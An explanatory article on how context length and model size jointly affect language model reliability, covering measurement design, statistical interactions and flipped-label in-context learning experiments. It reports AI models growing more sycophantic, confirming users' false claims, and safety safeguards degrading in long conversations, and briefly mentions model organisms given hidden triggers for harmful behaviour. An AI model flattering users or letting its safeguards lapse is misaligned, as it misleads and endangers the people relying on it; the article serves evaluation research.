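# How the effect of context length on language model reliability changes with model size

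## Background: context length, model size and what counts as a reversal

A language model's reliability depends on both its size and the length of its context, and the two interact, so extra text can make a model of one size fail more often and a model of another size fail less often. This complicates AI safety research, much of which relies on small models and short prompts, while many people hold long conversations with large models. If a model with 7 billion parameters refuses every harmful request in a test whose prompts run to a few sentences each, a company may not be able to infer how a model fifty times larger will behave two hundred messages into a conversation.

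A model that does well in a short conversation can fail in a longer one because of length alone. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly name a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its own safeguards. Tests often miss this because of how they are designed. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, point out that earlier studies of sycophancy (agreeing with a user against the evidence or the model's own better answer) often gave the model no preceding conversation.

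*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports that, across five models answering medical questions, 6.99% of responses were sycophantic in multi-turn conversations, compared with 2.53% in single-turn tests. Four of the models were more sycophantic in the multi-turn conversations, while the fifth, GPT-OSS-120B, stayed below 1% in both settings. Sycophancy did not vary consistently with model size either. In the multi-turn conversations, the rate was 8.64% for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and 9.45% for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

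### Models, tokens and context

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting one token at a time. A token may be a whole word or a fragment of one, and Anthropic's *Glossary* gives its length as roughly 3.5 English characters for Claude models. The model makes its predictions using its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that are adjusted during training and stay fixed while people use the model. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* uses the term parametric memory for knowledge stored in the parameters, such as a fact the model can recite from an empty prompt. Text that a user pastes into the chat, such as a contract, is part of the context.

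Model size means the number of parameters. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so their size ranking can depend on whether we count total parameters or only the active ones. DeepSeek V3.1, for example, has several hundred billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, so it is larger than a conventional 72-billion-parameter model by total parameters but smaller by active parameters.

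Context is all the text a model receives before it produces its next output. The context window is the maximum length of that text, and it has become much larger. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained most of their models on contexts of 1,024 tokens. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of a million tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for that model. A 500-token test prompt fills about 0.05% of a window that size.

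Much of the rest of the context window is filled with text that no user typed. This includes the operator's standing instructions, the results of web searches and other tools, and the model's earlier replies, since each turn of a conversation joins the input for the next. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows. A long conversation does not always produce a long context, because software around the model may replace early messages with a summary, and some models drop their earlier reasoning from the history. Anyone who wants to know how a model behaves "after two hundred messages" therefore has to find out what remained in the window by then.

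In-context learning is the ability to learn a task or pattern from the prompt without any change to the weights. A model given five sentences with their French translations, then a sixth sentence alone, will usually translate the sixth. Each worked example in such a prompt is called a shot. An early hint that this ability depends on model size came from Kaplan and colleagues, who measured prediction error at each position in the text. Error fell steadily as the amount of preceding text grew, and it fell faster over the early tokens in larger models. They suggested that larger models detect patterns from less context. If so, larger models might also respond more strongly to whatever pattern the context holds, whether careful corrections or harmful answers. But the study measured only prediction error on web text, in models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, so it is not enough to support a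 claim about safety.

Those early models also lacked post-training, the stage after initial text prediction that makes a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank sample outputs and further training favours the kind they ranked higher. Post-training can change how context length affects a model's reliability. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published two months after the admission about long conversations, reports OpenAI's estimate that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations chosen for their difficulty. Although this is the developer's own estimate on its own test, it is a reason not to attribute every difference between a small old model and a large new one to size.

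### Three patterns

For one model, the context effect is the change in its failure rate between a short and a long context. Write F(N, L) for the failure rate of a model with N parameters at context length L. The context effect is then

E(N) = F(N, long) − F(N, short),

and a positive value means that context does harm. The task at the end of the prompt should stay the same, or the comparison mixes length with difficulty. *CL-bench* (2026), a test of learning from material in the prompt, shows the problem. Most models there solve about 25–35% of tasks with up to 4,000 tokens of context and 5–10% with more than 32,000, but the longer material is also harder to learn and apply, so the fall is not a pure context effect.

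Two models tested at two context lengths give four failure rates, which can combine in several ways. The figures in the next three tables are invented.

In an unequal effect, context moves both models the same way by different amounts.

| Unequal effect | Short context | Long context | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 20% | 40% | +20 points |
| Large model | 5% | 10% | +5 points |

A researcher who had tested only the small model would be right that long contexts do harm but would overstate how much. That error is tolerable for safety purposes. The larger model can also suffer more, and then the researcher would understate the harm, which is less tolerable. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025) compared smaller and larger models from three providers and found that accuracy fell in all six when earlier conversation preceded the question. With the longest histories,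 Claude Sonnet lost 7% and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5%, while the two GPT models lost similar amounts, as did the two Gemini models. Haiku started with the lowest accuracy of the six, so it had less accuracy to lose. In the invented table, both failure rates exactly double, so whether the effect looks unequal depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference.

A crossing is a change in which model is the more reliable.

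| Crossing without sign reversal | Short context | Long context | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 10% | 15% | +5 points |
| Large model | 5% | 30% | +25 points |

Longer context harms both models here, so the small model's result correctly predicts the direction of the effect on the large one, but the models' ranking reverses. A company that compared the two on short prompts would pick the large model for long conversations and get twice as many failures as with the small one. Similar changes in ranking happen in practice. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median model lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy at the longer length, and one with 405 billion parameters dropped from 12th place to 17th, behind several much smaller models. Because the models also differ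 in training, these results show that rankings can change with context length, but not that model size causes the change.

In a sign reversal, context harms the model at one size and helps it at another.

| Sign reversal without crossing | Short context | Long context | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Large model | 20% | 10% | −10 points |

The large model is better at every context length, so nobody would choose the wrong model, but an engineer who saw only the small model's results might choose the wrong remedy. They would shorten prompts, which would double the large model's failure rate. It would be worse if the small model improved with longer context and the large model deteriorated, because an engineer who tested only the small model would see no problem, and the large model would then deteriorate in use.

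Crossing and sign reversal are two ways of reading the same four numbers. A sign reversal appears along the rows, when E(N) is positive for one model and negative for the other. A crossing appears down the columns. Let G(L) = F(small, L) − F(large, L) be the large model's advantage at a given length; a crossing means that G changes sign between short and long. The two readings are tied together by an identity:

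E(large) − E(small) = G(short) − G(long).

Statisticians call this quantity the interaction between size and context. It equals −15 points in the first table and −20 in the third. If a study published only the interaction, a harmless difference in degree would look much like a change of direction. The full table of rates would distinguish the two.

Medical statistics has established terms for part of this. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* defines an interaction as quantitative when a treatment helps every group of patients, or harms every group, to differing degrees. An interaction is qualitative when the treatment helps one group and is ineffective or harmful in another. The second definition is broader than sign reversal because it includes cases where the treatment has no effect in one group.

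That difference matters for a result that could be mistaken for a sign reversal. In *The Behavioral Ratchet* (2026), Prasad filled the 32,000-token windows of six models to varying degrees with synthetic conversation, then had the user assert something wrong and ask for confirmation. Between an empty and a full window, sycophancy rose from 27.7% to 38.4% in Gemma 3N, which has about 4 billion parameters, and fell from 7.4% to 5.5% in DeepSeek V3.1. The DeepSeek trend was not statistically significant, so the sensible reading is that added context made Gemma more sycophantic and had no clear effect on DeepSeek. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarises the study as finding a reliable effect only below roughly 20–24 billion active parameters. This oversimplifies Prasad's results, because sycophancy also rose in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 4.6% to 8.0%, with a significant trend.

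Longer context can also help some models and hurt others in a pattern that doesn't track model size. *RepoReasoner* (2026) asked models to predict the output of code, with either 10,000 or 30,000 tokens of retrieved context. The longer context slightly helped Qwen3-235B and slightly hurt DeepSeek-R1, both very large models, while a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 36.0% to 40.3%.

A claim that the effect of context "reverses" with size could mean any of the three patterns, even an unequal effect that only upsets an expected order, as with Sonnet and Haiku. The pattern determines what someone with only a small model to test can conclude about a larger one. If the effect is unequal, the direction of the result holds for the larger model. If there is a crossing, the direction still holds, but the ranking at short lengths is not a useful guide to the ranking at longer ones. If the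 sign reverses, even the direction can't be relied on.

### Why researchers test small models

Researchers often cannot test the large model itself, or cannot test it in the way the question requires. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, note that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised processors, so developers can train at full scale only once. Experiments that vary the training therefore have to use a smaller model. They define a proxy model strictly, as one that follows the original training recipe with far less computing power. In a wider sense, a proxy is any smaller model that stands in for a larger one. It may be a downloaded model from a different developer, in which case both the recipe and the size differ.

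Cost is a weaker excuse when the experiment only involves sending prompts. Prasad spent about $682 on more than 80,000 trials, and most of that money went to a second model that graded the answers. About 11,000 trials on the 72-billion-parameter model cost $20. But at a constant price per token, filling a million-token window costs about thirty times as much as filling a 32,000-token one.

Limited access is a harder obstacle to overcome. Researchers can inspect a model's internal activity or retrain it if it has open weights, meaning parameters that anyone may download. But developers of proprietary models routinely keep even the parameter count secret, as König and colleagues observe, so outsiders often cannot compare the most widely used models by size. Small models also suit experiments in which researchers deliberately build in a fault. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research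 Priorities* (2025) compares such "model organisms" to laboratory mice. For example, researchers might give a simplified system a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour and check whether their safety methods detect it.

Another advantage of open models is that developers often release them in several sizes trained by the same recipe. Comparing these sizes is the nearest thing to an experiment in which only size varies. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) used series from the Qwen and Gemma families to predict how well safety probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity, would work on the next size up. The predicted error rate was within 0.02 of the true one in 72% of cases. This is encouraging, but the next size up is only a modest increase, and the predictions were about the detectors, not the model's behavior in a long conversation.

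Other evidence suggests that small models can be poor proxies for larger ones. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) found that, given the same training data, smaller models produce much noisier results, which occasionally point in the wrong direction. König and colleagues point out that experiments on proxies alone cannot establish that a result holds at larger scale, because that requires testing larger models. A behaviour that appears only above some size will not show up in models below it, however many one tests.

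Someone who has a small-model result and must decide about a large model can first measure the context effect at every available size, using a measure that suits the decision. They can then look for evidence about the same kind of added text, since a finding about worked examples may not hold for irrelevant passages, a model's own mistakes, user pressure, harmful demonstrations or personal conversation. If models of different sizes differ, the next step is to check whether training could explain the difference. Only then is it worth extending a trend to the larger model and deciding whether the trend is good enough or the large model itself needs testing.

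## Measuring the effect of context length at each model size

When measuring the effect of context length, it is hard to keep everything else constant and to compare a small model that fails often with a large one that rarely fails.

### Setting up the experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether long conversations make models more likely to confirm a user's false claim, and whether the effect depends on model size. They would start by writing a set of false claims and a rule for what counts as a failure. They would then give every model each claim at every context length, always in the same words and at the end of the prompt.

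The added text needs the same care, because its content can affect accuracy far more than its length does. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a prompt and asked the model for the code. Liu held the prompt's length and the sentence's position fixed and changed only the surrounding text. With 32,000 tokens of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters answered correctly at least 96% of the time. When the surrounding text gave codes for many other things, and sometimes a different code for the river, accuracy was only 11–21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

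Someone who had tested only prompts full of rival codes would have blamed length for a loss that came from contradiction. To avoid this mistake, the researcher can run each long prompt in two versions, one with the kind of text under study and one with neutral filler of the same length. For any one model, the context effect then splits into two parts:

F(long, studied text) − F(short) = (F(long, neutral) − F(short)) + (F(long, studied text) − F(long, neutral)).

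The first difference on the right is the effect of length, and the second is the effect of content at a fixed length. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used this kind of control to study sycophancy. Adding 32,000 tokens of analytical conversation lowered the rate of inappropriate agreement by 1.45 percentage points on average. Conversation with personal content led to more agreement than technical conversation did in 13 of 14 models. This suggests that content caused the increase, at least at 32,000 tokens, the only added length tested.

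In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) padded prompts with blank space, which has even less content than neutral text. They also tried masking, which stops the model from attending to the added tokens but leaves the question just as far from the information needed to answer it. Accuracy fell in both cases, and they concluded that length alone reduces accuracy.

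But masked filler and blank space can both change accuracy themselves. In Liu's test, accuracy fell 46 points when 32,000 tokens of filler were masked, but did not fall when the same filler was left visible. Liu attributes this to the long gaps that masking creates between positions, which models never encounter in training. On multiple-choice exam questions, about 4,000 tokens of blank space cut the Qwen model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, whereas neutral text cut it only to 57.5%. When Du and colleagues inserted 30,000 tokens of blank space into school maths problems, Gemini gained 6.2 points but GPT-4o lost 7.0.

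Du and colleagues may still be right about some tasks. They also padded problems with ordinary essays, and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on exam questions fell by 24.2% at 30,000 tokens, even though the model could reproduce 970 of the 1,000 problems word for word. Liu found that length did almost no harm when models with at most 3 billion parameters only had to look up a fact. In a test that requires reasoning, visible neutral text may do harm too, so the researcher has to measure its effect rather than assume it is zero.

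The models should come in several sizes trained by the same recipe. For example, Qwen3 has six dense models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Dense models use all their parameters for every token.

### Choosing the lengths

The same number of tokens can fill very different shares of the context window, even for models in one series. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists windows of 32K tokens for the two smallest dense models and 128K for the other four, where K is 1,024.

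| Prompt length | Share of window, Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B | Share of window, Qwen3 4B to 32B |
|---|---|---|
| 8K tokens | 25% | 6% |
| 16K tokens | 50% | 12.5% |
| 32K tokens | 100% | 25% |
| 64K tokens | does not fit | 50% |
| 128K tokens | does not fit | 100% |

At 32K tokens, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's context window is full, while the 32-billion-parameter model's is only a quarter full. If the smaller model does worse, the cause could be its size or its full window. Comparing both models at full windows doesn't solve this, because the larger model then has to process four times as much text.

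Whether a study measures prompt length in tokens or as a share of the model's context window can change what it finds. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) studied the "lost in the middle" weakness, in which models make less use of information from the middle of a prompt than from its beginning or end. Studies with prompts of up to 6,000 tokens had found this weakness, but a study with prompts of about 100,000 tokens had not. Veseli and colleagues tested six models at seven prompt lengths, from 6% to 100% of each model's context window. In every model, the weakness appeared until the prompt filled about half the window. Beyond that, information at the beginning lost its advantage, so the middle no longer stood out as weaker. The earlier studies had seemed to conflict because they measured length in tokens.

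Whether to measure context length in tokens or as a share of the model's window depends on the decision. A company whose customers upload 20,000-token contracts should use tokens, because the contracts will be the same length whichever model it buys. Someone who wants to know whether models deteriorate near their limits should use shares. A researcher who tests all the combinations in the table can do both, comparing models along a row for equal tokens or at 50% and 100% for equal shares. Prasad avoided the problem by choosing only models with windows of the same size, which excluded models with larger windows.

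Two context lengths are too few to measure the effect, whatever the unit of length, because accuracy can fall and then recover as the context grows. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five models could tell if evidence supported or refuted a claim. It surrounded the evidence with text from Wikipedia's article on llamas and placed it at 11 depths in each of four prompt lengths, roughly 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. Accuracy generally declined as prompts grew, but in both Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, it dipped at 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000.

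Accuracy in these models falls between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, then rises between 4,000 and 8,000. Testing the smaller model over one range and the larger model over the other would therefore suggest that context length has opposite effects on them, even though they behave alike. The dip can be large. With the evidence 80% of the way through the prompt, Qwen3-32B judged 73% of the claims in one dataset correctly at 4,000 tokens and 82% at 16,000. All the filler came from a single passage, so the dip could partly depend on that passage, and using several would be safer.

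Very short contexts are worth testing too. In Prasad's study, sycophancy in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model jumped when neutral conversation filled just 1% of the window, or about 330 tokens. A researcher who compared only an empty window with a full one would attribute that jump to length, when it came from the presence of any earlier conversation. A sensible minimum is therefore four lengths besides the empty prompt, one of a few hundred tokens and three more spread up to the longest that people will use.

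### How the measure can decide the answer

Once the failure rates are in, the researcher has to choose how to compare them. The figures below are invented.

| | Short context | Long context | Change in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 20% | 40% | +20 | 2.7 |
| Large model | 2% | 6% | +4 | 3.1 |

The odds of failure are p/(1 − p), where p is the failure rate. They rise from 0.25 to 0.67 for the small model, an odds ratio of 2.7, and from 0.020 to 0.064 for the large model, an odds ratio of 3.1. Longer context therefore adds more percentage points to the small model's failure rate but multiplies the large model's odds of failure by more. The same pattern can occur in real data. In Prasad's results, Gemma 3N has the larger rise in percentage points, while the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model has the larger odds ratio.

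Percentage points are better for estimating harm to users because they translate directly into extra failures, which here are 200 per thousand long conversations with the small model and 40 per thousand with the large one. To compare how strongly context affects models with very different starting failure rates, odds ratios are better. Readers can calculate either measure if a paper reports all four failure rates.

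Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) imagined a memory experiment in which people's recall drops further over time under one condition than under another. The larger drop does not necessarily mean that they forget faster, because recall rate is only an indirect sign of the quality of the information in memory, which is what interests psychologists. Loftus drew four possible curves relating recall rate to information quality. The difference in forgetting remained under two of them, vanished under another, and reversed under the last.

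Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) give an everyday example in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*. On a 100 km trip, speeding up by 10 km/h saves 30 minutes if the starting speed is 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it is 60 km/h.

An interaction is removable if it disappears under some change of scale that keeps all the values in the same order. For example, if the large model in the table had gone from 2% to 5.2%, its odds ratio would have matched the small model's. The effects would still have differed in percentage points, at 3.2 for the large model and 20 for the small one, but the difference would have disappeared when they were measured as odds ratios.

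Changing the scale can't remove a sign reversal if the new scale keeps failure rates in the same order. In the earlier example, the small model's failure rate rose from 30% to 40% and the large model's fell from 20% to 10%. On any such scale, 40% is still above 30% and 10% is still below 20%, so the two effects still have opposite signs. A crossing also remains, because the scale can't change which model fails more often at a given length. The claim that longer context hurts small models more is therefore incomplete unless it names a scale, but the claim that longer context hurts small models and helps large ones doesn't need one.

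This guarantee holds only when the outcome is yes or no. Suppose graders score the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 10. On short prompts every answer scores 4, while on long prompts half the answers score 0 and half score 7. The failure rate rises from 0% to 50% if a score of 5 or more counts as a failure, but falls from 100% to 50% if the threshold is 3. The researcher should therefore set the threshold before looking at the results and use the same one for every model.

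Mistakes about removable interactions are easy to make. Wagenmakers and colleagues showed 100 psychology students and academics a graph of a removable interaction, and only four recognised that it was removable. They also examined 66 statistically significant interactions in one year's issues of a journal on ageing, and classified only four as impossible to remove.

### Floor and ceiling effects

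A failure rate can't go below 0% or above 100%, and these limits can hide an effect of context length. If a large model never fails on short prompts, an experiment can't show that longer context helps it. Similarly, an experiment has almost no room to show that longer context harms a small model that already fails 98% of the time.

In *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026), adding irrelevant text barely changed GPT-4.1's results on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. But the model answered only 3.8% of the questions correctly without that text, so it had little accuracy to lose.

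Small numbers of failures also make the measured rates uncertain. A model that fails none of 100 prompts could still have a true failure rate of about 3%, because a model with that rate would pass all 100 roughly one time in twenty. If the small model appears to get worse with longer context while the large one stays at 5%, that pattern is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Wagenmakers and colleagues call this pattern "borderline nonremovable". No change of scale could remove it if the large model's rates at short and long context were exactly equal, but a test near the floor or ceiling has little power to detect a small difference between those rates.

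The remedy is to include harder questions, so that every model fails some and passes others at every context length. Selecting the questions that a model failed in the short-context run would bias the measurement, because some of those failures were bad luck, and the model would do better on the same questions next time even if context length had no effect. Using separate runs to choose the questions and to measure the effect avoids this bias.

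### How many prompts the experiment needs

Detecting a difference between two context effects takes more data than detecting either effect alone, because the random error in all four failure rates adds up. With n independent prompts in each of the four cells, the usual approximation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × S / d².

Here 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. S is the sum of p(1 − p) over the four cells, and d is the difference between the two context effects.

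Suppose that context raises a small model's failure rate from 20% to 25% and leaves a large model's at 5%. The difference between the effects is 5 points, so d = 0.05. S is 0.16 + 0.1875 + 0.0475 + 0.0475 = 0.4425. This gives about 1,390 prompts per cell, or about 5,560 trials in total. Detecting half that difference would take roughly four times as many. Large effects take far fewer prompts to detect. If the small model went from 20% to 40% and the large one from 5% to 10%, about 190 prompts per cell would be enough.

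Even with 1,390 prompts per cell, the 95% confidence interval for the large model's change would be about ±1.6 points. The experiment could show that context length affects the two models differently, but it could not rule out a small effect on the large one.

To establish a sign reversal, a researcher has to show that longer context significantly harms one model and significantly helps the other. With the failure rates in the sign-reversal example, about 380 prompts per cell give an 80% chance that both effects are significant.

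These figures assume that the prompts are independent. Asking one question twenty times improves the estimate for that question but adds little information about others. Prasad's roughly 11,000 trials per model came from only 115 test items, so his statistical model included a separate term for each item.

Reusing the same prompts at every length usually reduces the number needed, because each prompt's difficulty then affects both sides of the comparison. The size of the reduction depends on how many answers change. Suppose, in the 5-point example, that with longer context the small model goes from passing to failing on 10% of the prompts and from failing to passing on 5%, while the large model changes on 2% in each direction. If the two models' changes are unrelated, about 590 prompts are enough instead of 1,390. The large model's failure rate would be 5% at both lengths even though 4% of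 its answers had changed.

### Answers that flip while the average stays still

Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They made ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each from strings of random letters and placed them before questions from four tests of knowledge and reasoning, with up to 500 questions per test. Each of eight models answered every question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, twice after each of the ten contexts.

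They used these answers to calculate the change in accuracy on each question. They defined instability as the average size of that change, whether up or down, and worst-tail degradation as the average fall in accuracy on the 10% of questions where it fell most. Both measures would be above zero even if the added text had no effect, because a model that is unsure of an answer gives different answers from run to run. To correct for this, they simulated the experiment using only answers given without added text, and subtracted the result from each measure.

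The table shows four of the models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change (points) | Instability (points) | Worst-tail degradation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

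GPT-4.1's average accuracy did not change, because gains on other questions offset a drop of about 20 points on the worst-affected tenth. The largest drop on the worst-affected tenth was 53.2 points, for Mistral Large 3 on a set of graduate-level science questions, where its average accuracy fell by only 3 points.

Noise does not fully explain these changes. When Zhang and colleagues split each model's answers on MMLU-Pro into random halves, the changes in one half correlated with those in the other at 0.73 on average. The average correlation between different models was 0.00, which suggests that one model would be a poor guide to the prompts on which another will fail. However, the eight models were not a size series, and models trained by the same recipe might have more failures in common.

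When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to reason step by step before answering, its worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points.

The tests measured correct answers, not refusals of harmful requests, so they don't show whether safety behaviour is equally unstable. But if refusals change similarly, a model could refuse 95% of harmful requests in both short and long conversations, yet comply in long ones with some requests it had refused in short ones. A safety study should therefore report both the context effect and how many responses changed in each direction.

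Which answers flip also depends on the length of the preamble. Ten tokens of random letters flipped some answers, but mostly on different questions from those that 10,000 tokens affected. For GPT-5.4, the correlation between the changes at those two lengths was only 0.08. The prompts that fail after a short preamble would therefore be a poor guide to those that fail after a long one, even for the same model.

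## Examples in the prompt: when larger models follow them and smaller ones do not

Unlike random letters, worked examples contain information about the question that follows, and they can push a model's answers in a consistent direction. Suppose a prompt contains 16 film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and ends with a new review for the model to label. The model can use its prior, meaning what it learned in training about words like "positive", which would let it label the review without any examples. It can also use the mapping between reviews and labels that the examples show.

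When the labels are correct, a model can reach the right answer from what it already knows or from the mapping in the examples, so researchers can't tell from a high score which one it used. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, recounts that examples raised GPT-3's accuracy on trivia questions from 64.3% to 71.2%, although they only helped the model use information it already had. The benefit of examples often grew with model size. To find out whether larger models also learn more from the mapping, researchers have to make it contradict what the models already know.

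### The flipped-label experiment

To test whether models follow the examples in a prompt, *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023) swapped the examples' labels, so that good reviews were labeled "negative" and bad ones "positive". The study covered six tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether a post contains hate speech, with 100 test items per task. Each prompt had 16 examples of each label, and the share of swapped labels rose in steps from 0% to 100%. The models are now several generations old, but later studies still build on the design.

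The test items kept their true labels, so a model that ignores the examples with flipped labels keeps its usual accuracy, and a model that always follows them scores 0%. A score near 50% means the model is guessing because the examples have weakened its prior without replacing it.

The models came from five families. GPT-3 had four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and Google's PaLM had three, at 8, 62 and 540 billion. Flan-PaLM consists of the same three PaLM models after instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks written as instructions. The other two families were InstructGPT and Codex, whose sizes OpenAI had not published.

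With correct labels, larger models scored higher. As the share of flipped labels grew, the accuracy of small models changed little, and it often stayed at or above 50% even when every label was wrong. The accuracy of large models fell far below 50%. For text-davinci-002, which the team took to be the largest InstructGPT model, it fell from 90.3% to 22.5%.

The line between small and large models is less clear than this suggests. The accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fell only to about 50%, so Wei and colleagues classed it with the small models, which behaved the same way. PaLM gives a cleaner comparison because its three sizes share the same training data and method, and its accuracy fell as low as 31%. But large models don't always follow flipped labels. No Flan-PaLM model did worse than guessing, because instruction tuning had made even the 540-billion-parameter model stick to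 its prior. Small models also don't always ignore flipped labels, since accuracy dropped at every size on the task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones. The team could not explain this drop.

A second experiment used labels unrelated to the task, "Foo" and "Bar", instead of labels that contradicted the model's prior. A model could only succeed by learning the mapping from the examples. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, and extra examples helped large models more. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the two smaller PaLM models scored no better than chance, while the largest scored well above it.

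### Why the same behaviour can be a skill or a failure

Suppose two companies send a model the same prompt, whose examples label complaints "positive" and praise "negative". The first company is screening reviews for complaints, so "positive" means that a review contains one, as in a medical test. The second company's labels are reversed by mistake, because someone swapped two spreadsheet columns. A large model that follows the examples will give the first company the labels it wants and the second company the wrong ones. A small model that ignores the examples will do the opposite.

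No model can serve both companies, because their prompts are identical. The first company can solve the problem by stating what its labels mean. The evaluator must similarly decide which answers count as failures, because the same results can show harm under one scoring rule and successful learning under another. Text-davinci-002 was right only 22.5% of the time when scored against the true labels, but up to 77.5% of the time when scored against the mapping in its examples.

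### Small open models and flipped labels

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, ran a similar experiment on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. It covered eight tasks and used one, two, four or eight examples in total. Three measures describe the answers:

- accuracy, the share that match the true label
- prior alignment, the share that match the model's own answer with no examples
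- prompt alignment, the share that match the label given by the mapping in the examples

For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, average accuracy was 69.5% with no examples, 79.3% with eight correct ones and 52.8% with eight flipped ones. On short film reviews, eight correct examples gave 92.5% accuracy and 89.8% prior alignment, so most answers were the same as without examples. Krishna Kumar concludes that examples refine the prior rather than replace it. The results on duplicate questions fit that conclusion less well. Accuracy rose from 40.6% to 78.4%, but prior alignment was only 34.9%, so the examples had changed about two-thirds of the answers.

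The paper's strongest claim, that small models cannot flip their labels at all, rests on a "semantic override rate" that was exactly zero in every test. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. Those labels always differ, so the rate would be zero even for a model that followed the flipped examples perfectly.

Prompt alignment is the better measure, and it shows partial flipping. With eight flipped examples, the instruction-tuned Llama model matched the flipped label on 52.6% of the short film reviews. The version without instruction tuning scored 37.4% by the true labels, so it followed the examples 62.6% of the time. Its accuracy had been 83.4% with two flipped examples and 66.4% with four, so it was still falling when the experiment stopped. These models don't flip reliably after eight examples, but they might with more. Wei and colleagues used 32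 in their two-label tasks.

Three of the eight models belong to the Gemma 3 series, which allows a comparison by size. The table gives their accuracy on two sets of film reviews.

| Model | Short reviews, 8 correct | Short reviews, 8 flipped | Long reviews, 8 correct | Long reviews, 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 84.2% | 66.9% | 83.2% | 59.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90.7% | 81.6% | 92.2% | 81.1% |
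| Gemma 3 12B | 93.1% | 63.0% | 95.0% | 57.4% |

With flipped labels, the 4-billion-parameter model lost the least accuracy on both sets, and the 12-billion-parameter model lost the most. Results from the two smaller models alone would have suggested that the 12-billion-parameter model would lose the least.

Other studies also suggest that no fixed number of parameters separates models that follow the mapping from those that don't. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) found that shuffled labels had little effect on a model with 0.13 billion parameters but clearly hurt models with 0.5 and 1 billion. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters learned flipped labels on some tasks. GPT-3, with more than a hundred times as many parameters, never did better than guessing in the 2023 experiment. The models differ in training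 and design as well as size, so "small" and "large" are useful only for comparing models within a series.

Small models can also follow examples closely when the pattern is simple enough. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six models eight animal descriptions, all labeled "cat", and then asked about a dog. The models had 0.8 to 8 billion parameters and no post-training. All six scored 12% or less, compared with 51–86% when the labels were balanced. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and 0% when all eight were.

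That model had the largest gap, 86 points, partly because some smaller models were close to guessing even with balanced labels and had less accuracy to lose. Randomly assigned labels did little harm. These results suggest that if every example in a safety classifier's prompt is labeled "safe", even a small model could miss an unsafe case, although Liu found that the usual chat format weakened the effect in one instruction-tuned model.

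### A theory of why larger models pick up more noise

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical explanation. In its simplest version, each example pairs a list of numerical features, x, with a label, y, that is a weighted sum of those features. The weights change from task to task, so the model has to work them out from the examples.

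The model is a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism by which language models relate different parts of a text. Given M examples and a new input x, it predicts

ŷ = (1/M) × Σ yᵢ (xᵢᵀ U x).

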